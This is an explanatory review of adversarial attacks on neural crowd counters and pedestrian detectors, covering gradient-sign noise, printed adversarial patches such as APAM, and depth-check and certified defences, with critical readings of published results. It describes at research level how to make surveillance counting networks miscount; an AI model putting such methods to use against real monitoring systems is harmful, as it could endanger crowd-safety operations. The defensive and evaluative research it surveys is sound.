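# Adversarial attacks on crowd-counting and pedestrian-detection networks

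## How networks count and find people, and what an adversarial input is

Crowd counting means estimating how many people appear in a photograph or video frame. Pedestrian detection means finding each person in the picture and drawing a box around them. Neural networks now do both. A neural network is a program that learns a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, from labelled examples. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a benchmark of 26 counting networks, lists video surveillance, traffic management and monitoring large public gatherings among the applications.

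A count that is too low can leave the people running an event unaware that a space has become dangerously full. *Composition Loss for Counting, Density Map Estimation and Localization in Dense Crowds* (Idrees, Tayyab and colleagues, 2018) mentions the disasters at the Love Parade and the Hajj when explaining why counting dense crowds matters. A count that is too high could cause false alarms in video surveillance (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting*).

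An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a network give a wrong output. A person looking at the changed picture would still count the same crowd. The harm from a small change depends a good deal on which of three main forms the network's output takes.

### Density maps

The training data for a counting network are photographs in which annotators have put one dot on every head. A grid with a 1 at each dot and 0 everywhere else is so sparse that networks have trouble learning it, so most counters learn a blurred version. Li, Zhang and Chen (2018), in *CSRNet*, replace each dot with a Gaussian, a smooth round bump, and scale it so that its values add up to 1. The density map D is the sum of the bumps for all N heads:

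D(x) = G₁(x − x₁) + G₂(x − x₂) + … + G_N(x − x_N)

Here xᵢ is the position of head i. Each bump adds up to 1, so the whole map adds up to N, minus whatever spills over the edge of the picture. Bumps can overlap, since two overlapping bumps still add up to 2. In dense scenes, Li and colleagues set the width of each bump to 0.3 times the average distance to the three nearest heads, which keeps the bumps narrow where people stand close together.

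The network then learns to produce such a map from the photograph alone. CSRNet's backbone, the part that extracts features, is the first ten layers of VGG-16, an older image classifier. Further layers turn the features into a grid with one eighth of the photograph's height and width, so a photograph of 512×512 pixels gives 64×64 = 4,096 cells. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted map and the true one. The count is the sum of the cells' values.

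One head usually takes up several cells of a density map, so a cell may hold a value such as 0.03 or 0.4, and no single cell represents a person. Density maps are still the most common choice. Of the 26 networks that Hasan and Peng tested, 15 produce density maps, five give a count for each block of the image, two give a single number for the whole image, and four give locations.

### Points

*Rethinking Counting and Localization in Crowds* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2021) dispensed with the blurring. Its network, P2PNet, is a point-regression model, which outputs a coordinate and a confidence for each head. It starts from fixed reference points, normally four for every block of 8×8 pixels, so a 512×512 photograph has 64×64×4 = 16,384 candidates. For each candidate, the network predicts an offset, which moves the point towards a nearby head, and a confidence between 0 and 1 that a head is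 there. The count is the number of candidates with a confidence above 0.5. *EHNet* (2025) counts people with the same scheme of offsets, confidences and a threshold.

The difficulty lies in training, which requires deciding which candidate should represent which head. The network learns to overcount if several candidates are matched to one head, and to undercount if several heads share one candidate. Song and colleagues therefore match every annotated head with exactly one candidate, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the set of pairs with the lowest total score. A pair's score rises with the distance between head and candidate and falls with the candidate's confidence. All unmatched candidates serve as examples of background, and the network learns to give them low confidence.

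### Boxes

A pedestrian detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score, and drops those that score below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same person, so non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, removes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

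In a crowd this step also removes real people. In *CrowdHuman*, a dataset of crowded scenes, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2018) explain that a low overlap limit deletes people who stand partly behind others, while a high limit lets duplicates through. Their images average 22.6 people and 2.4 pairs of people who overlap by more than 0.5. With the limit at 0.5, even a detector that placed every box perfectly would lose at least one person from each such pair. Some systems detect heads instead of bodies, and Shao and colleagues name people counting as one use of head detection. In very dense scenes, though, most of each body is hidden, and Li and colleagues say this is why detection performs poorly there and why researchers turned to other methods.

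### Why the three outputs fail differently

Suppose a change to the photograph raises each of the 4,096 cells of a density map by 0.01. The sum rises by 40.96, so the network's count rises by about 41 people. The added values don't look like heads, because a head marked by a bump with a standard deviation of one cell has a peak of about 0.16, sixteen times the added value.

This requires the errors to have the same sign. If each cell moved by 0.01 up or down at random, most of the errors would cancel, and the typical change in the count would be 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64, less than one person. A deliberate change can therefore shift the count much more than ordinary noise of the same size.

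If every confidence in P2PNet rises by 0.01, only the candidates that were between 0.49 and 0.50 cross the threshold, so the count may not change at all. A detector behaves the same way. If its threshold is 0.5, a stretch of empty pavement that scores 0.05 has to gain 0.45 before a false person appears, and a pedestrian who scores 0.90 has to lose 0.40 before the box disappears. Each score that crosses the threshold produces an error of one whole person. Non-maximum suppression complicates this, because a false box with a high score can remove the real boxes it overlaps.

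So a threshold absorbs small errors that a sum adds to the count, but it doesn't make point-regression models or detectors safe. An attacker who can move scores by 0.4 pushes them across the threshold, and one change that lowers the confidence of every head at once can remove a large part of a crowd from the count. Only experiments can settle whether attackers can move scores that far.

### Measuring the errors

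The standard measure for counters is the mean absolute error (MAE). For N test images with estimated counts Cᵢ and true counts Gᵢ,

MAE = (1/N) Σ |Cᵢ − Gᵢ|

Papers usually add the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives more weight to large misses:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (Cᵢ − Gᵢ)² ]

If a network is off by 10 people on one image and by 90 on another, its MAE is 50 and its RMSE is 64. Many crowd-counting papers label the RMSE "MSE". Li and colleagues do this, and their formula includes the square root. Song and colleagues report an MAE of 52.74 and an "MSE" of 85.06 on one dataset. The 85.06 must be an RMSE, because a true MSE can't be smaller than the square of the MAE, which is about 2,780 here.

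Three collections of photographs recur in this research. ShanghaiTech A contains crowded scenes from the internet, and ShanghaiTech B contains sparser street scenes from Shanghai. Idrees and colleagues assembled the third, UCF-QNRF, from Flickr, web searches and footage of the Hajj. Its images are larger and show more of the surroundings, and the most crowded one contains 12,865 people. The last column of the table gives the median MAE of Hasan and Peng's 26 networks on clean (unaltered) test images.

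| Dataset | Images | Heads marked | Test images | Mean count per test image | Median clean MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A | 482 | about 241,700 | 182 | 433 | 63 |
| ShanghaiTech B | 716 | about 88,500 | 316 | 124 | 7.9 |
| UCF-QNRF | 1,535 | 1,251,642 | 334 | 719 | 94 |

If an attack added 41 people to a count, the change would be smaller than the ordinary error on ShanghaiTech A but about five times the ordinary error on ShanghaiTech B. The effect of an attack also depends on picture size. The photographs in ShanghaiTech B have about 790,000 pixels, which makes roughly 12,300 cells at one eighth of the height and width. Adding 0.01 to each cell therefore adds about 123 people, which doubles the average count.

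The MAE also doesn't show whether a count was too high or too low. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting*, and others use both attacks that raise the count and attacks that lower it, and the MAEs of the two kinds are not on the same scale. An attack that lowers the count can't raise the MAE above the mean true count, since a count can't fall below zero, while an attack that raises the count has no such limit. On the test images of ShanghaiTech A, the limit is 433, which is the MAE of a network that reports nobody at all.

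Models that locate people need other measures. The miss rate is the share of people present whom the model fails to find. Lowering the detector's score threshold reduces the miss rate but produces more false boxes. Researchers on pedestrian detection therefore often use a log-average miss rate, which *FeatureNMS* (2020) describes as an average of the miss rate at nine settings, from one false box per hundred images to one per image. *NOH-NMS* (2020) notes that this measure is particularly sensitive to false positives. A detector with many high-scoring false boxes needs a stricter threshold to stay within the allowed number, and the stricter threshold drops real people. An attack can therefore raise this miss rate just by adding false pedestrians.

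Average precision (AP) combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of people it finds. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over object classes. A box traditionally counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, but *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) also reports a stricter version that averages AP over minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

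A successful hiding attack lowers the mAP, but the mAP can also fall when the detector still finds everyone. If a pedestrian's score falls from 0.95 to 0.60, some false boxes may now rank above the true one, which would lower the mAP. A camera system with its threshold at 0.5 would still draw the box. The share of people missed at a fixed threshold is therefore a more useful measure of whether an attack works in practice.

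### Two kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is any change to the input that is meant to cause a wrong output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classes these attacks as evasion, because the attacker alters the input and leaves the finished network unchanged. Backdoors are a separate problem. Sun and colleagues explain that the attacker adds altered images and false counts to the training data so that the network later miscounts whenever a chosen trigger pattern appears.

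A bounded perturbation may change every pixel, but each one only slightly. If x is the photograph and δ the change, the attacker feeds the network x + δ and keeps every entry of δ between −ε and +ε. The usual limit is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. A 512×512 colour photograph has 786,432 of these values, and the attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each one. *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mentions two other limits, one on the number of changed pixels and one on the overall size of the change.

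An attacker with access to the weights can calculate those directions by working out, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would push the output towards the desired error. The list of these effects is the gradient. Projected gradient descent, a standard method that NIST describes, changes the pixels a little in the direction the gradient indicates, pulls back any change larger than ε, and repeats. On a density-map counter, the desired error might be a larger sum, and the procedure then looks for small errors that all raise the count.

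A patch changes only one region, and inside that region the pixels may take any value. Liu and colleagues write the altered picture as

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ

where the mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In words, the patch replaces what was there. Theirs measures 81×81 pixels, about 0.83% of the image. Anyone can see a patch of this kind, at least up close, although Wu and colleagues argue that small ones are hard to spot in a dense crowd.

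Part of a patch's effect may come from covering people rather than from its pattern. A plain grey square that covers ten heads lowers the count by about ten. A good experiment therefore includes a control perturbation, which is an unoptimised change of equal size or area, such as a grey square for a patch or random noise for a bounded perturbation. Only the difference between the attack's effect and the control's is evidence of an adversarial effect.

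### Digital and physical attacks

In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image data. In a physical attack, the attacker puts something in front of the camera, such as a printed sheet or a piece of clothing. This distinction largely follows the two kinds of perturbation, because changing every pixel of a surveillance image slightly requires access to the data between the camera and the network, while a printed patch only has to be in the camera's view. Someone with access to the data could perhaps replace the whole image.

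Physical attacks are harder to carry out. According to NIST, a printed pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, and despite the limits of the camera. NIST also considers detectors harder to fool than image classifiers, because the pattern has to work against many boxes of different sizes at once. Results from pasting a patch into image files are therefore weak evidence about printed patches, and the studies that matter most for surveillance are those in which researchers printed and filmed the pattern.

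There is also little evidence so far that criminals need optimised patterns. The prominent real-world cases in NIST's survey concern face recognition, phishing pages and malware. The people who tried to get past face recognition used masks, wigs, deepfakes and pictures of other people, and the phishers mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights. This is a strong assumption, made mainly because, as NIST notes, it tests a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. Some black-box attackers can still send the model many pictures and study its outputs. Someone standing in front of a surveillance camera normally can't, because the counts go to the operator.

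The remaining option is an indirect attack, in which the attacker builds the perturbation on a model whose weights are available, the surrogate, and then uses it against another model, the target. Any effect on the target is called transfer, which is possible because separately trained models often rely on similar features. Wu and colleagues call the surrogate a "substitute" system, and Liu and colleagues call it a "source" model. In their black-box tests, Liu and colleagues do not let the attacker query the target or adjust the patch later.

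Even a test this strict may give the attacker more help than it seems to. NIST defines a middle category, grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as access to data that resemble the training data. The attacker has this advantage if the surrogate and target were both trained on ShanghaiTech A and the attack also uses images from that dataset. The operator of a real camera may instead have trained the network on private footage from the same spot.

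The transfer ratio is a simple measure of transfer. It is the counting error on the target divided by the counting error on the surrogate, the model on which the attacker built the perturbation. If a perturbation produces an MAE of 400 on the surrogate and 200 on the target, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that the target did worse than the surrogate. Because a counter makes errors without any attack, the ratio can be above zero even when the perturbation has no effect on the target. For example, if the target's clean MAE is 70 and the surrogate's MAE under attack is 400, a perturbation that doesn't affect the target still has a ratio of 70/400, or about 0.18. The ratio is therefore informative only alongside the target's clean error and its error under a control perturbation.

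## Faint noise over the whole image, and two defences against it

One of the first attacks researchers tried on density-map counters was a white-box attack with a bounded perturbation. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how much such a perturbation can change a count.

### The gradient-sign step

Let C(x) be the network's count for picture x, and let gᵢ be the gradient of C for colour value i, meaning the number of people the count gains per unit increase in that value. For a small change δ,

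C(x + δ) ≈ C(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

This first-order approximation treats the network as a straight line close to x. Each δᵢ must stay between −ε and +ε, so no term of the sum can exceed ε|gᵢ|. A term reaches that value when the attacker raises the pixel by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative, which is δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). The largest possible change in the count is therefore

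ΔC ≈ ε Σ |gᵢ|

Reversing every sign lowers the count by the same amount.

A 512×512 photograph has 786,432 colour values, scaled here from 0 to 1. In an invented example where the average absolute gradient is 0.001 people per unit and ε is 8/255, the count can move by 786,432 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 25 people, although each value contributes only about 0.00003 of a person. If the changes had random signs and the gradients were equally large, the count would typically move by about 0.03 people.

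The approximation gets worse as the change grows, because the gradients change too. An attacker can take the full step at once, as in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), or many small steps, as in projected gradient descent.

### The attack on three datasets

Liu, Salzmann and Fua (2019), in *Using Depth for Pixel-Wise Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Crowd Counting*, tested both versions on CAN, their own published density-map counter. They set ε to 15 on the scale of 0 to 255, nearly twice the usual limit of 8, and ran the attacks for either one step or 19.

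They also used two objectives. The untargeted attack pushes the density map as far as possible from the map for the clean picture. The targeted attack pulls it towards a false map in which every value is higher by one. Every cell then starts the same distance from its target, so the first targeted step is the count-raising step derived above. As written, the formula for the untargeted attack would make a single step change nothing, because the map starts out equal to the clean map and the gradient of the distance between them is zero. The single step did raise the errors, so the code presumably differed from the formula, perhaps by using the annotated map instead of the clean one.

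ShanghaiTechRGBD has 2,193 pictures with depth measurements from a sensor and an average of 66 heads per picture. MICC has 3,358 frames from a fixed indoor surveillance camera, with about five heads per frame. Venice has 167 outdoor frames, with depth derived from the geometry of the scene. The perturbation covered only one quarter of each picture because the study also tested whether a defence could find the altered part. The table gives the MAE.

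| Attack | ShanghaiTechRGBD | MICC | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.32 | 0.52 | 21.92 |
| Untargeted, 1 step | 61.56 | 2.45 | 78.75 |
| Targeted, 1 step | 60.31 | 1.66 | 202.54 |
| Untargeted, 19 steps | 64.55 | 3.13 | 48.56 |
| Targeted, 19 steps | 62.86 | 1.90 | 112.17 |

The errors on ShanghaiTechRGBD grew about fourteenfold. A quarter of a picture in that dataset typically contains 16 or 17 people, so an average error above 60 probably means that the attacks mostly raised the estimates. But in one example with 51 people, the estimate fell from 51.8 to 18.1.

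On Venice, 19 steps did less damage than one. A likely reason is that the attacks optimise the map rather than the count. A map with false people on the left and missing people on the right is far from the original, but its sum, which gives the count, may hardly change. Small steps that partly undo each other can also leave many pixels short of the limit of 15, whereas the single step moves each pixel by the full amount.

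The tables in the study include no control perturbation, but Hasan and Peng's benchmark offers a rough substitute. In it, ordinary Gaussian noise multiplied the counting error by 1.82 on average. The datasets, networks and noise levels differ, but a fourteenfold increase is much larger. The 19-step untargeted attack on Venice multiplied the error by only 2.2, so random noise might have done nearly as much there. The effect also depends heavily on ε. With ε = 1, the error on ShanghaiTechRGBD was about 6, not far above the 4.32 on clean images.

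*Generative Adversarial Perturbations with Cross-paradigm Transferability on Localized Crowd Counting* (Anisha, Wang and Chellappan, 2026) compares its own attack, in which a second network learns to produce the noise, with several older ones at the usual limit of 8/255. One older attack, a gradient-sign variant that randomly transforms the picture during the optimisation, raised the MAE of FIDTM, another density-map counter, from 28.1 to 77.1 on ShanghaiTech A, where pictures average 433 people. The error rose from 128 to 273 in pictures of more than 1,000 people, but only from 2.8 to 4.3 in those with fewer than 100.

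### Checking the count against depth

The defence in the 2019 study gives the network a second task, estimating how far each pixel is from the camera. One encoder turns the picture into features, which one decoder uses to produce the density map and another uses to estimate depth. Noise that distorts the features enough to change the count will probably distort the depth estimate as well, and the operator can know the scene's true depth in advance.

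For each pixel j, the system calculates the relative depth error

|Z_est(j) − Z_ref(j)| / Z_ref(j)

where Z_est is the network's estimate and Z_ref is a reference the attacker can't alter. It flags the pixel if this error exceeds 5% of the largest error in the training data. The second task doesn't cost any accuracy. CAN's clean error on ShanghaiTechRGBD was 4.82 without depth training and 4.32 with it.

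On ShanghaiTechRGBD, the attacks raised the average depth error in the altered area from about 0.8 metres to between 2.4 and 2.8 metres. Liu, Salzmann and Fua scored detection by the intersection over union of the flagged and altered areas, which was 0.54 to 0.58 on ShanghaiTechRGBD, 0.46 to 0.49 on MICC and 0.36 to 0.49 on Venice. If the two areas are equally large, a score of 0.54 means that the check finds about 70% of the altered pixels and that about 30% of the pixels it flags are unaltered.

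The study compares these scores with random flagging, which gets 0.14 or 0.20 depending on how many pixels it flags. Flagging every pixel is a fairer baseline and would get 0.25, since a quarter of each picture was altered. The depth check clearly beats that baseline, but several of the rival methods, which look for pixels where the network is uncertain, do not. On ShanghaiTechRGBD, the best rival method compares the outputs of several networks, and it reached 0.32 to 0.36 against the same attacks.

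The 5% threshold is less well supported than the study suggests. It gave the best score for all eight attacks on ShanghaiTechRGBD, but for only four on MICC and three on Venice. An operator would also need to know how often the check raises an alarm on untouched pictures, which this score doesn't measure.

### An attacker who knows about the check

The study also tested attackers who know about the depth check and have the weights of both decoders. They try to change the density map while keeping the depth map as it was, and a weight λ sets how much the second aim matters. With λ = 0.01, the 19-step untargeted attack lost almost none of its force. The counting error was 63.8 instead of 64.6, while the detection score fell from 0.58 to 0.45. Larger weights made the attack both weaker and harder to find:

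| λ | Counting error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.8 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 36.7 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 0.30 |

Liu, Salzmann and Fua conclude that such an attacker can't mount an effective attack while avoiding detection. But in their results, the check only forces the attacker to settle for a smaller error. That error, 14.8, is still more than three times the clean error, and the detection score of 0.30 is close to the 0.25 from flagging everything. A better attack might also do more damage at the same detection score. The one they tested penalises every change in depth, although an attacker only needs to keep each change below the threshold. They also point out that attackers have easily defeated other detectors by targeting them directly.

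Wu and colleagues raise the practical objection that depth information is "not generally available" in crowd counting. This is less of a problem for a fixed camera, because the operator can measure the scene once or work out its depth from the geometry, as in Venice. The 2019 study also tested a reference from a separate network that estimates depth from a single photograph. The scores against attackers unaware of the check fell only slightly, to between 0.48 and 0.51 on ShanghaiTechRGBD. But the counter still needs training pictures with known depth, and the large collections of crowd photographs from the internet have none. The objection therefore holds for counters trained on those collections and for moving cameras.

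### Bounding the count in advance

Testing a network against a list of attacks can't rule out a stronger one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from digit recognition. Projected gradient descent with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to make a network misclassify a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search within the same limit on changes to the image found a version that the network classified as a two.

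A certified bound avoids this problem because it covers every perturbation within the limit, including those nobody has found. Interval bound propagation, the method Gowal and colleagues used, starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel and works out the range of every value in the next layer, then the next, up to the output. For a layer that computes Wx + b, the midpoint m and half-width r of each range become

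m′ = Wm + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Many networks follow this with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It applies to both ends of the range, so −0.1 to 0.3 becomes 0 to 0.3.

Take a layer with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and let ε be 0.1. Its two outputs are

- h₁ = x₁ + x₂, with midpoint 0.8 and half-width 0.2, so it lies between 0.6 and 1.0
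- h₂ = x₁ − x₂, with midpoint 0.2 and half-width 0.2, so it lies between 0 and 0.4

The ReLU changes nothing here, because neither range goes below zero. Suppose the next layer computes h₁ − h₂. The method gives a range from 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. But h₁ − h₂ equals 2x₂, which lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The computed range is correct but twice as wide as necessary, because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent when both depend on the same inputs.

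This slack builds up from layer to layer. A two-layer example in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) has a true maximum of −0.3 and an interval bound of 0.6. A bound below zero would prove the network safe, so the method fails to certify it even though it is robust. Gowal and colleagues found that training can remove much of the slack if it penalises wide ranges, because the network then learns weights for which the bounds are fairly tight.

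### The Bound Tightening Network

Wu, who was also the first author of the 2021 patch study, applied interval propagation to density maps in *Bound Tightening Network for Robust Crowd Counting* (2024). The method gives a lowest and a highest value for each cell of the map. Every count that an attacker within the limit could produce lies between the sum of the lowest values and the sum of the highest.

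The training loss combines the ordinary error, the worst error the ranges allow, and a penalty on large weights. The penalty helps because r′ = |W|r, so smaller weights give narrower ranges. Training uses the ordinary error and the penalty for the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data), gradually adds the worst-case error over the next 150, and weights the two errors equally for the last 200.

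Wu used MCNN, a small crowd-counting network from 2016. The certified error in the table is the distance from the true count to the farther end of the range, averaged over the test pictures. The first row gives the ordinary MAE on clean pictures.

| Pixel limit ε | ShanghaiTech A, normal training | ShanghaiTech A, bound training | ShanghaiTech B, normal training | ShanghaiTech B, bound training |
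|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 110 | 121 | 25 | 35 |
| 1/255 | 2,968 | 157 | 667 | 39 |
| 3/255 | 20,883 | 236 | 5,048 | 47 |
| 5/255 | 49,628 | 327 | 11,538 | 55 |

The bound is useless for a normally trained network, so the figure of 49,628 doesn't mean that an attacker could add that many people. Bound training makes the bound informative, in large part because of the weight penalty. Without the penalty, the certified error on ShanghaiTech A at 1/255 was 1,031 instead of 157.

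On ShanghaiTech B the guarantee has some value, since an error of 55 is less than half the average crowd of 124. On ShanghaiTech A it is weak, because the certified error at 5/255 is 327, not far below the 433 of a network that always counts zero people. The largest noise limit Wu tested is below the usual 8/255 and only a third of the noise in the 2019 attack. Wu reports no attacks on these counters, so it isn't clear how much of the 327 is real vulnerability and how much comes from a loose bound.

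The guarantee also reduces accuracy. On ShanghaiTech B the error on clean pictures rose by 40%, though Wu calls the loss on clean pictures acceptable. The Bound Tightening Network's clean error on ShanghaiTech A is about twice the median of the 26 counters that Hasan and Peng tested, and on B it is more than four times the median. Much of that gap comes from the choice of MCNN, which had the highest error of all 26 on both datasets. It is unclear whether bound training would work as well on a larger modern counter, because the slack can build up more over more layers.

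The proof doesn't cover patches, because it assumes that every pixel stays within ε of its original value, and an attacker can change the pixels inside a patch by more than that. The range for each of those pixels would have to start as the full range of possible values, and Wu's results don't include that case. Wu and colleagues had earlier proposed a different certified defence for patches, randomized ablation, which gives the network only a random sample of the pixels.

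No later certified method for crowd counting seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest recent work concerns networks that output a single number. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use randomized smoothing, which averages the network's predictions over many copies of the input with random noise added. The average changes slowly as the input changes, because the noisy copies of two similar pictures are largely alike. In its simplest form, their result guarantees that the average moves by less than a tolerance t as long as the perturbation is smaller than

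R = σ √log(1 + t²/V)

where σ is the strength of the added noise and V is the variance of the predictions. R limits the overall size of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Including the gradient of the average makes the guarantee stronger.

Zhang and Frank tested this on artificial functions, on estimating the rotation of handwritten digits and on estimating age from faces. For age, with a tolerance of six years, the average certified R was 2.15, compared with 0.82 for an earlier smoothing method. For the 64×64-pixel faces in this test, an R of 2.15 covers any change of up to about 5/255 in each colour value. In a 512×512 crowd photograph, the same R would cover only about 0.6/255 per value. Smoothing a counter would also mean adding strong noise, which in the age test had a standard deviation of three quarters of the colour range, to pictures in which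 many heads are only a few pixels wide.

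## A printed patch that inflates the count

Wu's interval bounds don't cover patches. Three years earlier, Wu and colleagues presented the first patch attack on crowd counters, Adversarial Patch Attack with Momentum (APAM). They attacked five density-map counters, tried a printed patch in a shopping mall, and proposed randomized ablation as a defence.

### How the attack works

APAM takes the true density map of a picture and multiplies every cell by ten. The result, l*, is the false map the attacker wants the network to output. The attacker then looks for the patch that minimises

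J(f(x′), l*) + γS

Here x′ is the picture with the patch in it, f(x′) is the network's density map, and J measures the distance between that map and the false one. S is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring positions, and γ sets its weight.

The targeted attack in the 2019 depth study added one to the target for every cell, including empty ones. APAM instead multiplies each cell's true value by ten, so the target for an empty cell stays at zero. When J is the squared difference, the usual loss for density maps, the densest areas also dominate the attack. A cell with a true value of 0.4 starts 3.6 below its target and contributes 12.96 to the loss, while a cell with a true value of 0.04 starts 0.36 below and contributes only 0.13. Liu and colleagues later found that APAM transfers poorly to other counters, and they name the zeros in empty regions as one weakness of its objective.

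The "momentum" in the name refers to how the attacker combines the gradients from successive steps. If gₜ is the gradient at step t, the direction of the next change depends on

qₜ₊₁ = μqₜ + gₜ/‖gₜ‖

where μ is the share of the old direction that carries over. With μ = 0.9, for instance, a push that stays the same from step to step builds up to ten times its original size, while one that changes sign every time shrinks to about half. This helps the search pass through small dips in the loss where it might otherwise get stuck. Wu and colleagues also argue that it makes the patch work on more networks, but their tables don't compare the attack with and without momentum.

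The attack rotates and interpolates the patch's initial random noise to prepare the patch for different viewing angles and distances. Wu and colleagues describe these transformations as part of the initialisation, so it isn't clear how much they help the finished patch work when the view changes.

### White-box errors

The five networks handle heads of different sizes differently. CSRNet uses dilated filters, which have gaps between their sampling points and so cover a wider area. CAN adds information about each spot's surroundings, and DA-Net adapts the area its filters cover. MCNN has three parallel columns with small, medium and large filters. CMTL first assigns the picture to a rough crowd-size group, then uses that group to help estimate the density map.

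Wu and colleagues tested square patches of four sizes on ShanghaiTech A. The table gives the MAE when they built and tested the patch on the same network.

| Network | No patch | 20×20 | 40×40 | 81×81 | 163×163 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 68 | 113 | 179 | 312 | 464 |
| CAN | 62 | 303 | 315 | 386 | 410 |
| DA-Net | 72 | 102 | 141 | 147 | 250 |
| MCNN | 110 | 230 | 252 | 318 | 432 |
| CMTL | 101 | 185 | 260 | 313 | 403 |

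An 81×81 patch, which covers about 1% of a picture, more than quadruples CSRNet's error. The study looks for a patch for each test picture, so the attacker has both the network's weights and the exact photograph. Someone who puts up a poster has to choose the pattern before the camera records the scene.

A patch of only 400 pixels almost quintuples CAN's error. One possible reason, which Wu and colleagues didn't test, is that CAN mixes local features with averages over large parts of the picture, so a small patch could affect distant cells.

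Even the strongest attack fell far short of the intended tenfold increase. A network that output ten times the true count would have had an MAE of about 3,900, which is nine times the average crowd of 433. The highest error in the table is 464.

The errors also don't prove that the counts went up, since only one of them exceeds 433, the MAE of a network that reports zero people in every picture. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence in a test that changed the target from 10 times the true map to 5, 20 and 100 times. At 100 times, the errors of CSRNet, CAN, MCNN and CMTL were between 479 and 533. To average above 433, a network must have reported more than twice the true count on at least some pictures. The study also shows a picture of 255 people for which the estimate rose from 267 to 369.

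The same test casts doubt on the conclusion that DA-Net is relatively robust, because much of its apparent robustness disappears when the attacker chooses a higher target. With a target of 5 times the true map, DA-Net's error was 164 and CSRNet's was 372. The errors rose to 400 and 492 with a target of 20 times, and to 424 and 533 with 100 times.

### Two real targets out of five

For the black-box attack, Wu and colleagues optimised one patch against CSRNet, CAN and DA-Net by averaging the three losses, then tested it on those networks and on MCNN and CMTL. Only the MCNN and CMTL results are black-box, because the attacker had the weights of the other three networks, though Wu and colleagues listed all five as black-box attacks.

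| Network | Role | No patch | 20×20 | 40×40 | 81×81 | 163×163 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | surrogate | 68 | 100 | 130 | 271 | 425 |
| CAN | surrogate | 62 | 194 | 234 | 321 | 405 |
| DA-Net | surrogate | 72 | 98 | 108 | 114 | 152 |
| MCNN | target | 110 | 137 | 143 | 151 | 164 |
| CMTL | target | 101 | 107 | 110 | 137 | 170 |

When the attacker didn't have the network's weights, the 81×81 patch raised MCNN's error by 41, compared with 208 in the white-box attack. For CMTL the increases were 35 and 211. The increases without the weights were therefore roughly a sixth to a fifth as large.

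The transfer ratio makes the effect look bigger than it is. The three surrogates' average error was 235, which gives a ratio of 0.64 for MCNN and 0.58 for CMTL. But a patch with no effect on the targets would still have scored 0.47 and 0.43.

Wu and colleagues call the black-box attacks "somewhat weaker" and note that CSRNet and CAN remain vulnerable to them, as one would expect of networks used to build the patch. They suggest that DA-Net, MCNN and CMTL held up well against small patches because building a patch on several networks strengthens those networks, as adversarial retraining would. But the attack changes only the patch, not the networks' weights, and MCNN and CMTL weren't used to build it. A simpler explanation is that these two networks rely less on the features the patch exploits. DA-Net was used, but a patch that has to work on three networks at once is a compromise, and this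 one seems to work better on CSRNet and CAN.

Wu and colleagues had no earlier patch attack as a baseline, so they tested random patches and put those experiments in the supplementary material. The tables contain no control perturbation, so readers can't tell from the article alone how much of MCNN's rise from 110 to 151 came from the optimised pattern. Covering people explains little of it, since a patch over 1% of the picture hides about four people in an average crowd of 433. A busy texture might explain more. Liu and colleagues mention that counters confuse leaves and birds with crowds, and a square of random noise might have a similar effect.

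### The shopping mall

For the physical test, Wu and colleagues printed a patch, placed it in a large shopping mall and took photographs. They report an error rate for each network, defined as the change in its count divided by its count without the patch. The counts printed beside the pictures give exactly the reported error rates, so each rate comes from a single pair of photographs.

| Network | Count without patch | Count with patch | Error rate |
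|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 42 | 263 | 526% |
| CAN | 35 | 379 | 983% |
| DA-Net | 46 | 162 | 252% |
| MCNN | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| CMTL | 39 | 9 | 77% |

The patch, which filled less than 6% of the picture, added 344 people to CAN's count but made MCNN and CMTL miss most or all of the people they had counted before. The error rate doesn't show this difference because it ignores whether a count is too high or too low. It also can't exceed 100% when the count is too low, so MCNN's 100% is the worst possible undercount.

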